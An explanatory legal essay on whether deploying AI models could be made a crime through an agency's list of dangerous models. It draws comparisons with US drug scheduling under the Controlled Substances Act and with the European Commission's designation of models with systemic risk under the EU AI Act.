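# Criminal Liability Based on a Regulator's List of Dangerous AI Models

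## What would it mean to make a crime depend on a list of AI models?

Most criminal statutes describe the forbidden conduct in full, but some let an agency define part of it. In the best-known case, US drug law, Congress made unauthorised dealing in a "controlled substance" a crime, and the Drug Enforcement Administration can add substances to the schedules that define the term. A similar statute for artificial intelligence could make it an offence to deploy a listed model without authorisation. Congress would write the offence and set the penalty, and an agency would keep the list. A listing would be an official decision that the restriction covers a named model or a described class of models. Each listing would widen the crime without a new vote in Congress.

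A list is attractive partly because developers release models faster than a legislature can study them, and partly because it allows prosecution before any harm occurs. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill in October 2026 that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Liability under that bill would require a hack, whereas deploying a listed model would be an offence even if nothing went wrong.

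### Models, weights and copies

An AI model is software that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as text or computer code. Its weights store what it has learned. California's law on frontier AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. A large model has billions of weights, stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy.

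A developer can let other people use a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and answer requests over the internet, often through an API, the interface a customer's software uses to send those requests. The developer can then cut off a customer or switch the model off. Alternatively, it can publish the weights for download, after which anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal risks facing AI regulation, therefore treats API access and the release of weights as separate things for a government to control.

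People who download a model's weights often change them. One way is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further, usually on a small amount of specialised material, to suit it to a particular job. This produces a derivative model, which has different weights but gets most of its ability from the original. Distillation uses the original model, or its outputs, to train a smaller model with similar abilities, without changing the original.

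These details matter to a criminal court. Suppose a company releases Model A on 1 March, both on its own servers and as downloadable weights, and an agency lists it on 1 June. By then a hospital is running Model B, a copy of A that it has fine-tuned on medical text. A rival company has trained an equally capable Model C without using A.

### The parts of the offence

An element of a crime is a fact that the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt. The one-sentence offence includes an act (deploying), a thing (the listed model), an unstated state of mind, and an exception for people with authorisation.

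Legislators have defined "deploy" in different ways. In California, it means letting someone else use, alter or copy a frontier model, or build it into other software. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), in the version introduced in 2025 and published by the New York State Senate, had a wider definition that included simply using a frontier model. If the hospital runs B on its own computers for its own staff, it probably isn't deploying B under California's definition, but it is under the New York bill's. Neither text imposes its main duties on a mere user, but if a drafter borrowed one of these definitions for a crime that "whoever" can commit, the choice would determine whether hospitals can commit it.

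To prove that a listed model was involved, a prosecutor must show that the model was on the list on the day of the act and that it is the one the defendant deployed. Both are simple to prove for A, which runs on its developer's own servers under its own name. The case involving B depends entirely on whether B is the listed model.

Mens rea is the state of mind that a crime requires, and statutes often require knowledge. The hospital's managers may know that they are running a model but not that it descends from A, or they may know that it descends from A but not know about the listing. A statute could require knowledge of all these facts or only some of them. If it required no guilty state of mind for one of them, liability would be strict on that element, and the hospital's honest mistake about that fact would be no defence.

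The exception matters because somebody has to be able to test a dangerous model, if only to find out whether it should stay on the list. The California definition excludes making a model available mainly for development or evaluation, and the 2025 New York bill had a similar exclusion. A listing statute could do the same, or it could require testers and hospitals to apply for permission. It would also have to specify whether the prosecutor must show that the defendant had no authorisation or the defendant must produce one.

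### A number, a verdict or a list

Congress would still have to choose how the law identifies dangerous models. It could set a numerical threshold in the statute, describe the danger and let a jury decide whether a model poses it, or have an agency decide beforehand which models are dangerous.

California's reporting rules define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. New York's amended act uses the same threshold, according to the law firm summary in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If a crime used this test, the prosecutor would have to prove how much computing went into the model but would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. A developer could work out before training whether its model would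 meet the test. California's legislature appears to value this, since its law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year and, when recommending changes, to consider how early a person can tell whether the definition applies and whether outsiders can check the answer.

The 10^26 threshold measures training compute, which Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, call a rough proxy. They point to o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models of this kind also do better when they get more time to think about a question, which a count of training operations doesn't capture. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models cross the threshold. The count itself is also open to dispute. Developers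 train models on text that other models have produced, and it is unclear whether the computing behind that text counts, or whether steps lost when a training run fails and restarts from a saved point count twice.

Ball and Ramakrishnan say that each of these questions has many possible answers. A bad answer in a reporting law means some paperwork for a company, but in a criminal trial the defence could exploit every one of these questions. Worse, a jury could convict someone over a large model that nobody thinks is dangerous, and would have to acquit someone over a small one that everybody does. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate large developers as companies and give less weight to the properties of particular models. That may be right for reporting and supervision, but an offence aimed only at large developers would not cover someone who downloads A's weights and offers them to the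 public.

The 2025 New York bill based its prohibition directly on danger, barring large developers from deploying any frontier model whose deployment "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through certain criminal conduct by a model acting with limited human intervention. The penalties were civil, with a maximum of 5% of the cost of the computing used to train the developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15% for later ones.

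A proposal from September 2026 would use a description of this sort to define a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison for individuals. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that can easily be modified to do so. It would also forbid systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors announced the bill before releasing its full text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026), so the statutory definition may be tighter than the summary's.

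A test like that gives the prosecutor the hardest job of the three. The prosecutor must prove the danger or the capability beyond reasonable doubt, as an element of the crime, using expert witnesses whom the defence will answer with its own. The test leaves unclear how broad a "broad range of tasks" must be, and whether the human in the comparison is an average adult or a specialist. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe dangerous model properties as murky and contested, and they doubt that anyone yet knows how to measure them well. Two juries could disagree about the same model, and a developer with only its own test results to go on would not know for certain whether its model met the test until the verdict. But a description of danger needs no agency to keep it up to date, and it would apply to C on the day of its release as readily as to A. It also keeps the most important question before a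 jury.

If a crime depends on a list of models, an agency decides before any prosecution, by its own procedure, that Model A is too dangerous for general release. This largely spares the court from having to predict how the model will behave. The prosecutor must prove that A was on the list, that the defendant deployed it after it was listed and without authorisation, and that the defendant had whatever state of mind the statute requires.

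A listing gives the developer certainty only once the agency acts. After 1 June the company knows whether Model A is covered. On 1 March it could only guess from the agency's criteria, and it had already paid for the training, which Ball and Ramakrishnan put at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars for a frontier system. A fixed number would be more useful to a developer at the planning stage, though a listing gives more certainty once it is made. Congress could also combine the two by letting an agency revise the number. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered this but were not persuaded, because even a well-maintained number would still be a proxy.

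Approval regulation and registries resemble a list of forbidden models but work differently. Under approval regulation, as Mark and Scher call it, a developer must satisfy the government that a model is safe before releasing it, much as a drug company must before selling a medicine. A listing offence instead leaves every model lawful until the agency lists it. A registry does not by itself restrict any model. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national databases in which developers would enter a model's size, training data and test results before deployment, with fines for failing to register. A registry could help an agency find models to list, but an entry would not imply that a model was dangerous.

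### The law as it stands

As of early December 2026, no US federal, California or New York statute makes it a crime to deploy a model because an agency has listed it as dangerous. California and New York each have an AI law, but both are mainly about disclosure. California's lets the Attorney General sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's, in the amended form that takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets civil penalties starting at $1 million and rising to $3 million for later violations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine mentions no ban on deployment among the New York law's provisions. New York will publish a list of large developers that have filed their disclosure statements, not of dangerous models.

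Congress has passed very little AI legislation. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed one enacted law as of December 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found many bills but "limited movement toward enacted legislation" in 2026. The campaign group behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal of 4 December 2026, points out that no federal law requires even a risk evaluation before release. The government restricted two named models in June 2026, but it used export-control law, which targets exports rather than deployment itself.

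Lawmakers have proposed letting an agency decide which models are dangerous before. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) describes a 2024 Senate bill, now defunct, that would have set up an office to evaluate models for national security risks and prohibited the deployment of risky ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills now before Congress would give the government power to block dangerous models. In the European Union, providers of models officially classed as carrying "systemic risk" already have extra duties. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes one of them, the duty to report serious incidents.

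### What the three models leave open

Model A was lawful for three months. Does its developer commit a crime on 1 June by leaving the servers running overnight, and if not, how long does it have to switch them off? The developer cannot recall the downloaded weights. Is it liable for copies that strangers keep making, even though its own act of publication ended in March? If the developer thinks the agency misjudged A, where can it challenge the decision, and must it take A down in the meantime or can it wait and make the argument at trial?

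The hospital's position depends on whether B is still Model A. Fine-tuning has changed the weights, perhaps only slightly, and perhaps in ways that make B safer. Somebody has to decide how much change makes it a different model, and whether a hospital that never read the listing should have known about it. C shares no weights with A but may pose the same danger. If the listing names only A, C's developer can keep selling C, and the agency must start again with C and each later model. A listing broad enough to cover C would have to describe a kind of model, and C's developer would again have to guess whether the description fits. The agency's decision of 1 June also raises a constitutional question, because officials, not Congress, made supplying Model A a crime.

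## How does an agency's list of drugs become part of a crime?

In US drug law, an agency's list becomes part of a crime through the definition of a "controlled substance". The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 defines the term as a drug or other substance on one of five schedules. The Act allows the Attorney General to add drugs to the schedules, and the Attorney General has delegated that job to the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Under the Act, section 841 of title 21 of the U.S. Code forbids people to "knowingly or intentionally" manufacture, distribute or dispense a controlled substance without authorisation, or to possess one intending to do so. Section 844 forbids simple possession, with an exception for people who obtained the drug on a valid prescription.

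Suppose a prosecutor charges someone with selling flualprazolam, a sedative that US regulators have never approved as a medicine. Congress defined the forbidden acts, the required state of mind and the penalty in a statute. That statute covers flualprazolam because DEA added the drug to schedule I by an order in 2023.

Congress wrote the first schedules itself. The U.S. Code (2018) still contains those original lists, with heroin in schedule I and methadone in schedule II. They cover each drug under any chemical, common or brand name. An AI list would need a similar rule, since a company can easily rename a model.

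### The five schedules

Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use in the United States, and no accepted safety even under medical supervision. Schedule II drugs also have a high potential for abuse, and abusing them can lead to severe dependence, but they have an accepted medical use. Drugs in schedules III, IV and V also have an accepted medical use, and their potential for abuse decreases with each schedule, as, roughly, does the risk of dependence.

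Schedule I is much stricter than the other schedules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), people may produce, dispense and possess schedule I drugs only in federally approved studies, while patients can generally get drugs in the other schedules on prescription. Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid about 100 times as potent as morphine, is in schedule II because doctors use it to treat pain.

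### How DEA adds a drug permanently

DEA can begin the process of listing a drug on its own initiative, at the request of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), or on a petition from any interested party. After gathering data, DEA must ask HHS for a written scientific and medical evaluation and a recommendation. The recommendation binds DEA on scientific and medical matters, and if HHS recommends against controlling the drug, DEA cannot list it. A law enforcement agency therefore cannot widen the crime by this route without a health agency's agreement.

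Section 811(c) sets out eight factors for the decision:

1. the drug's potential for abuse, in itself or compared with other drugs
2. scientific evidence of its effects on the body
3. how much scientists currently know about it
4. the history and present pattern of its abuse
5. how widespread, long-lasting and significant the abuse is
6. the risk to public health
7. how far users become psychologically or physically dependent
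8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a drug already on a schedule, meaning a substance used to make it

The Act does not assign weights to the factors or set a threshold score. DEA decides whether the evidence as a whole shows enough potential for abuse to justify control, and if so it proposes a rule. Interested people can ask for a trial-like hearing, in which the parties put evidence on a formal record. DEA must base its final rule on that record.

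HHS and DEA have disagreed about how far HHS's conclusions bind DEA. The Justice Department's April 2024 opinion, *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana*, concluded that HHS's view on whether a drug has an accepted medical use does not bind DEA, but it treated the scientific and medical findings behind that view differently. According to The Regulatory Review's *Who Is Really in Charge of Drug Scheduling?* (2026), the opinion settled the dispute in DEA's favour. Marks's *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers* argues that agencies and courts have misallocated the authority that Congress divided between the two. Anyone drafting a similar law for AI models would have to define this division of authority in the text. Whether a model can help a novice build a weapon is a scientific question, but deciding whether its benefits justify leaving it on the market also requires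 judgments that are not scientific.

The marijuana case also shows how slow the formal procedure is when contested. The Attorney General proposed in May 2024 to move marijuana from schedule I to schedule III. According to the FDA Law Blog, the proposal drew more than 43,500 public comments, and in January 2025 the presiding judge paused the hearing while several parties appealed. A later final rule covered only approved or regulated marijuana products.

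### Temporary scheduling

Section 811(h) gives DEA a faster way to list a drug. DEA must find that the listing is necessary "to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety", and it can place the drug only in schedule I. It has to consider just three of the eight factors: the history of abuse, the scope of abuse and the risk to public health. In doing so, it must look at actual abuse, diversion from lawful channels, and secret manufacture, import or distribution. DEA publishes a notice of its intention and grounds, notifies HHS in writing, and waits at least 30 days before issuing the order. DEA must take any comments from HHS into account, but HHS cannot veto the order. In *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2017), DEA interprets the law as not requiring it to invite public comments.

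A temporary listing lasts for two years, and DEA can extend it by up to a year while it works on a permanent one. Until 2012, a temporary listing lasted one year and could be extended by up to six months. Selling the drug is a crime from the day the order takes effect, as it would be under a permanent listing. The Act bars judicial review of the order, so a manufacturer cannot sue to overturn it. However, the Supreme Court accepted in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that a defendant can challenge the order at trial.

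The 30 days are a minimum. DEA wrote to HHS on 27 May 2025 about O-desmethyltramadol, an opioid that the body produces from the painkiller tramadol, and HHS replied on 11 June that it had no objection (DEA, 2026). DEA published its notice on 24 June 2026. Its running list of regulatory actions dates the temporary listing to 12 August, more than fourteen months after the letter (DEA, 2026).

### Flualprazolam, 2017 to 2026

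Flualprazolam is closely related to alprazolam, the sedative sold as Xanax. US forensic laboratories reported it once in 2017 and 1,305 times in 2021, according to DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2023). DEA handled it together with four similar sedatives. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) describes the later steps.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 2017 | A US laboratory first reports flualprazolam in a drug seizure |
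| 4 March 2020 | A UN commission votes to control it internationally |
| 27 October 2021 | DEA tells HHS that it intends a temporary listing |
| 3 January 2022 | HHS replies that it has no objection |
| March 2022 | DEA asks HHS for the evaluation that a permanent listing requires |
| 23 December 2022 | DEA publishes its notice of intent |
| 26 July 2023 | The temporary listing takes effect |
| 18 June 2025 | HHS sends its evaluation and recommends schedule I |
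| 25 July 2025 | DEA extends the temporary listing and proposes a permanent one |
| 2 March 2026 | DEA publishes the final rule |
| 1 April 2026 | The permanent listing takes effect |

Flualprazolam was an easy case because nobody asked for a hearing, only 19 people or groups commented, and the two agencies agreed. It still took about six years to get from the first seizure to a temporary listing, and almost three more to make that listing permanent. For most of the first six years, selling the drug was probably not a crime under the Act, because the analogue clause covers only relatives of drugs in schedules I and II, and the approved benzodiazepines are in schedule IV.

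HHS took three years and three months to produce its evaluation and delivered it about five weeks before the temporary listing was due to expire. Under the limits that applied before 2012, even an extended listing would have lapsed in January 2025, before HHS had finished. The Act requires HHS only to answer "within a reasonable time". A drafter who wanted a similar two-stage procedure for AI models would be wise to set a fixed deadline for the evaluation.

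### Listing a class of drugs

Listing drugs by name encourages chemists to make drugs that aren't on the list. Between 2015 and the end of 2017, DEA issued six temporary orders covering nine relatives of fentanyl. By early February 2018, it had issued eight orders covering seventeen substances. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2018) explains that each time DEA listed a substance, manufacturers abroad altered the molecule again and smuggled in a version that wasn't listed.

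On 6 February 2018 DEA therefore listed a description. The fentanyl molecule is built around a six-sided ring containing a nitrogen atom, called the piperidine ring. Attached to one side is a phenethyl group, which is a benzene ring on a short carbon chain. On the other side, a second nitrogen atom holds another benzene ring (the aniline ring) and a small fragment called a propionyl group. A "fentanyl-related substance" is one that differs from fentanyl by one or more of these changes:

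- any other single ring replaces the benzene ring in the phenethyl group
- the phenethyl group carries additions from a fixed set, such as alkyl, hydroxyl, halo or nitro groups
- the piperidine ring carries additions from a similar set, which also includes esters and ethers
- another single aromatic ring replaces the aniline ring
- another acyl group (the chemical family that propionyl belongs to) replaces the propionyl group

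The class leaves out anything DEA has listed separately. It includes substances that nobody had yet sold in the United States, and DEA admitted that it could not name them all. DEA defended this by pointing out that substances with these changes had produced effects similar to fentanyl's, so it was reasonable to expect the same of the rest. When DEA identifies a member of the class, it publishes the name, as it did for five substances in *Chemical Names of Previously Controlled Fentanyl Related Substances* (2019). The order had already made those five illegal in February 2018.

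The procedure was also much quicker than flualprazolam's. DEA wrote to HHS on 6 November 2017, received a reply by 29 November, published the notice on 29 December and issued the order less than six weeks later.

The class contains thousands of chemicals, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that DEA could not complete the ordinary procedure for making it permanent because too little was known about many of them. Congress extended the temporary order on the day it was due to expire in February 2020, then extended it several more times. It finally wrote the description into schedule I through the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act*, which became law on 16 July 2025. The Act defines the class by the same five chemical changes as the temporary order. The Attorney General may publish a list of substances that meet the definition, but a substance that meets it is illegal even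 if it is not on the list.

Selling flualprazolam is a crime because DEA has named the drug, whereas selling a fentanyl-related substance is a crime because it fits the description in the law, and the list of names is a convenience. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service think the description is too broad, because it may include inactive substances, and too narrow, because it leaves out dangerous opioids with other structures. The 2025 Act has no fast procedure for removing a substance that turns out to be harmless, and it applies mandatory minimum sentences to some offences involving fentanyl-related substances.

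A chemist can compare a molecule with the five changes on paper, but nobody can tell what an AI model can do by inspecting its weights. Another entry in schedule I may be a better precedent. It covers synthetic cannabis-like drugs that belong to certain structural families and also activate a particular receptor, as shown by laboratory tests ("binding studies and functional assays"). A class listing for AI models would probably have to depend on test results too.

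### Which factors carry over to AI

Some of the eight factors could apply to AI models with little change. An agency could ask how much researchers know about a model, just as DEA asks how much they know about a drug, and it might often find that they don't know enough. Risk to public health would become risk to public safety, which would include attacks on computer networks and power grids.

Potential for abuse also has a counterpart for AI models, but the criterion has to be broader. "Abuse" covers people taking drugs and people misusing models, but it would miss the harm a model may do while acting with little human direction, which the 2025 New York bill treated as a separate route to critical harm. The comparison with other drugs is still worth keeping, because listing Model A achieves little if it gives a would-be poisoner nothing beyond what a search engine or a freely available model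 already provides.

Pharmacological evidence carries over less well to AI models. Laboratory studies showed that flualprazolam acts strongly on a known receptor in the brain, and one pure sample of it will behave like another. An AI model's abilities vary with its instructions, the software tools connected to it and the time it has to work on a problem. A test that brings out a dangerous ability is good evidence that the ability exists, but testers who find nothing may have asked in the wrong way.

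In practice, drug and AI regulators differ most in the evidence they have about the history and scope of abuse. DEA can draw on a national database of results from forensic laboratories that handle over 96% of the roughly one million state and local drug analyses done each year. There is no equivalent for AI misuse. A developer that runs Model A on its own servers can log what customers do with it, but nobody keeps central records of how people use downloaded copies. Mandatory incident reports, like those the EU requires from providers of models with systemic risk, would fill part of the gap.

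Better data would not help with a new model, because the first serious harm on its record could be an epidemic it helped someone start. Drug harms accumulate, so when DEA acted against the fentanyl class, it could cite 20,145 overdose deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone in the year to January 2017. The lack of a record matters most for an emergency listing, because two of the three factors that DEA considers under section 811(h) concern abuse that has already happened. DEA did list fentanyl relatives that had never reached the market, but it had abundant evidence of deaths from chemically similar drugs. An agency facing an unfamiliar model could rely only on the third factor, the risk to the public. To allow emergency listings before the first disaster, Congress would have to let the agency act on test results alone.

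Dependence has no useful counterpart for AI models, because the attachment some people form to chatbots has nothing to do with whether a model can help build a weapon. The Act uses dependence to help sort drugs among schedules II to V, so an AI statute with several tiers would need another scale, perhaps the severity of the harm or how much expert help a user would still need.

The precursor factor is relevant to AI because a downloadable model is, in a sense, the precursor of everything that people train from it. Section 811(e) lets DEA list an immediate precursor of a listed drug without making the usual findings about the precursor. If someone fine-tuned Model A into a dangerous hacking tool and the agency listed the tool, a rule copied from section 811(e) would mean the agency could also list A without finding that A was dangerous. Under the Act, DEA can't then list another substance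 merely because it is a precursor of that precursor. An AI statute would need at least that limit, because developers often build each model from an earlier one.

### Who would do the health department's job

In the ordinary procedure, HHS assesses the science and can block a listing. Several bodies could assess the science for AI models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for national security risks, the Energy Department's laboratories have the classified knowledge needed to judge nuclear risks, and HHS employs specialists in dangerous pathogens. Evaluating one powerful model might require all three.

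It is harder to decide who should have the power to block a listing. In drug law, that power works as a check partly because HHS and DEA have different missions and different bosses. If the Commerce Department both kept the list and supplied the scientific evaluation, one cabinet secretary would oversee both jobs. Giving the veto to an outside panel of scientists would avoid that, but many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that make them.

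The evaluators would also need access to the model. DEA chemists can analyse a seized drug without asking its maker. A testing body can likewise download Model A's weights, but if a developer keeps a model on its own servers, outsiders can examine it properly only if the developer cooperates or has a legal duty to provide access. A statute would have to create that duty before it could require a sound evaluation.

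### What would replace accepted medical use?

Under the Controlled Substances Act, a dangerous drug is almost completely banned unless it has an accepted medical use, in which case it is available on prescription. For a drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved, DEA's traditional test of accepted medical use requires that the drug's chemistry be known and reproducible, that studies adequately show its safety and efficacy, that qualified experts accept it, and that the evidence be widely available. Etizolam, one of the four sedatives that DEA listed together with flualprazolam, is an approved medicine in Italy, India and Japan but is in schedule I in the United States.

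A direct translation, "no currently accepted lawful use", would not work for general-purpose models. Model A writes letters, translates documents and fixes software, and so would almost any model dangerous enough for an agency to consider, so none of them could go on the strictest list. Emergency listing would have the same problem. DEA's 2018 order on fentanyl relatives excluded any substance with an FDA approval or exemption in effect. If an AI statute similarly excluded every model with a recognised use, the agency could make hardly any emergency listings.

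The agency could instead ask whether a model has an important lawful use that a less dangerous model can't serve. If Model A finds promising antibiotics and nothing else does, the agency would have a reason to restrict it less severely. Letter-writing shouldn't count as such a reason if a dozen unlisted models do it equally well. This test seems the closest match to the role medical use plays for drugs, though the result could change whenever a competitor released a new model.

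Congress could also distinguish between users instead of uses. DEA registration already does this for drugs by letting approved researchers work with schedule I substances that others may not handle. Under the 2025 fentanyl law, scientists who already hold a schedule I registration can continue studying a newly listed drug if they apply within 90 days to have it covered. A similar rule would let safety researchers keep testing A after 1 June, and a broader one could let the hospital keep using B.

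The agency could instead restrict only some forms of a model, as drug law does with some substances. Cough medicines with small amounts of codeine are in schedule V, and DEA can exempt certain prescription mixtures whose other ingredients remove the potential for abuse. In 2026 DEA moved to list 7-hydroxymitragynine, an opioid-like compound found in the kratom plant, only "above a specified threshold". An AI agency might likewise list Model A without its safeguards and leave the protected version lawful. That could work while A stays on its developer's servers, but once people have the weights, some of them can train the safeguards away and turn the lawful version into the banned one.

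## How does the European Commission designate AI models with systemic risk?

The European Union's AI Act is the closest existing law to an official list of risky AI models. It puts extra duties on the provider of any general-purpose model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate a particular model as having systemic risk. As in drug scheduling, officials apply statutory criteria to a particular product, but a provider can go on selling a designated model.

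Most models should enter the category without a designation. A model qualifies automatically if it is as capable as the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this once the model's training has used a set amount of computing. The Commission needs to designate only the models that this rule does not cover or that providers have failed to report.

### The presumption at 10^25 operations

Under the automatic rule in the European Commission's *Article 51*, part of its online edition of the Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. The main test of whether a model is general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025),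 is whether training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can produce language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can do only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, doesn't count however much computing went into it.

The European Commission's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models, and treats training compute as only one way of approximating them. The total includes compute used to improve the model before release, such as through fine-tuning. The Commission has also addressed one of the disputes that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about what to count. Its published answers tell developers to count the compute used to generate synthetic training text, unless that text is publicly accessible, but they don't have to count the compute used to train the model that generated it.

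Those answers and the guidelines give the Commission's reading of the Act. They don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The most advanced models keep improving, so a model can pass 10^25 operations and still be far behind them. The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a binding rule that the legislation empowers it to adopt and that the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block.

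### Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks after their model meets the high-impact condition or they learn that it will. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, notes that this deadline can fall before training ends. The Commission considers this fair because large training runs need so much hardware that providers must plan their computing in advance, and it expects them to estimate the total before the run starts. The Commission can therefore know about a powerful model before anyone outside the company has used it, whereas the DEA's record of flualprazolam in the United States began with a drug seizure.

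Suppose the developer of Model A used 2 × 10^25 operations to train it, and A turned out to be mediocre. When it notifies the Commission, the developer can submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that A, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. Test results showing that A is well behind the best models would be the obvious evidence. The burden is on the developer, so A stays in the category unless these arguments persuade the Commission.

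Safeguards generally don help a developer argue against designation. If a model has always been able to explain how to culture a pathogen but now refuses to, the Commission still considers the risk present, though perhaps acceptable. This avoids the loophole that would arise if the Commission listed only the unprotected version of a downloadable model.

The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, so they continue while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties specific to systemic risk end from that day. The Commission can also consider evidence that arrives after the notification and say when it would reconsider the question.

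A US criminal statute could include this presumption in its listing procedure, where a developer argues with an agency. The presumption would be much harder to use at trial, because the prosecution can't simply leave it to the defendant to show that a model is harmless.

### Designation by decision

The Commission can designate a model that falls below the computing threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models that qualify automatically. A small but capable model such as o1-mini might need this kind of designation. The Commission can also designate a model with systemic risk that it discovers without being notified. It probably couldn't designate a model that only designs proteins, however dangerous, because the category is limited to general-purpose models.

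The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The Commission selects them, and the legal text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires them to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The panel needs a simple majority to issue an alert, according to the implementing rules in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*.

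Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, the scientific panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or already meets the conditions in Article 51. The first of these is the ground that Article 52 mentions for designation. The panel must explain its reasons, describe the facts and give a contact for the provider. The Commission must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before using its investigative powers in response.

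Neither the panel nor the Board can veto a designation, whereas HHS can veto a permanent drug listing. The Commission may ignore the panel's alerts and may designate a model the panel has never discussed. This much discretion seems reasonable when designation triggers duties such as testing and incident reporting. It would seem much less reasonable if designation made selling the model a crime, because the same institution would choose the experts, judge their evidence and enforce the result.

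Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces Annex XIII, the part of the Act that contains the criteria for these decisions:

- the number of parameters, or weights
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computing used for training, which the Commission can also estimate from cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and what counts as advanced for each
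- test results, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
- whether it has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Act presumes at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- the number of registered end-users

As with the eight factors in US drug law, the Act gives the criteria no weights, and the Commission makes an overall assessment. But four of the drug factors concern abuse or the risk to public health, while Annex XIII doesn't mention misuse, injuries or deaths. Its first three criteria describe how the provider built the model. The criterion on testing is the most closely related to whether a model is dangerous.

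The two criteria on reach are useful for supervision, because a fault in a popular model can affect many people at once, but they don't show that a model should be illegal. A translation model with 10,000 business customers may deserve careful monitoring, but its popularity isn't a reason to imprison its developer for supplying it. The presumption about business users establishes only that the model has a high impact on the market, and the Commission still has to decide whether it presents systemic risk.

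### Reconsideration and the public list

If the Commission designates Model A on 1 June, its developer can first ask for a reassessment on 1 December. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. An outdated benchmark or the release of far more capable models might qualify. The Commission must take the request into account but can decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months to ask again.

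This procedure is of little help to a developer that thinks the designation was wrong from the start, because that argument isn't new. The developer would have to sue in the EU courts, normally within about two months under the EU treaties.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The list should include both models that qualified automatically and those the Commission designated. In US drug law, the public learns what is illegal from the published schedule. Customers, researchers and rival companies would learn from the EU list which models are subject to the extra duties. Those duties would not depend on publication, however, so they apply to a model above the threshold even if the list omits it.

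As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model or published the list. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a notice from the start of enforcement in August, names no designated model. The lack of designations isn't very surprising, because the companies with the most powerful models should already have notified the Commission under the 10^25 rule. The panel had also only recently held its first meeting, and it could not issue formal alerts until 2 August 2026, the date artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90* gives for that article's entry into force. The missing list is harder to explain, since providers have had to notify the Commission about qualifying models since August 2025.

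### What the classification requires

The Commission's answers to developers list four additional duties, which apply whether a model is classified automatically or designated. The provider must evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. It must record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and the hardware that runs it against theft, leaks and unauthorised access. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or by proving that another method is adequate.

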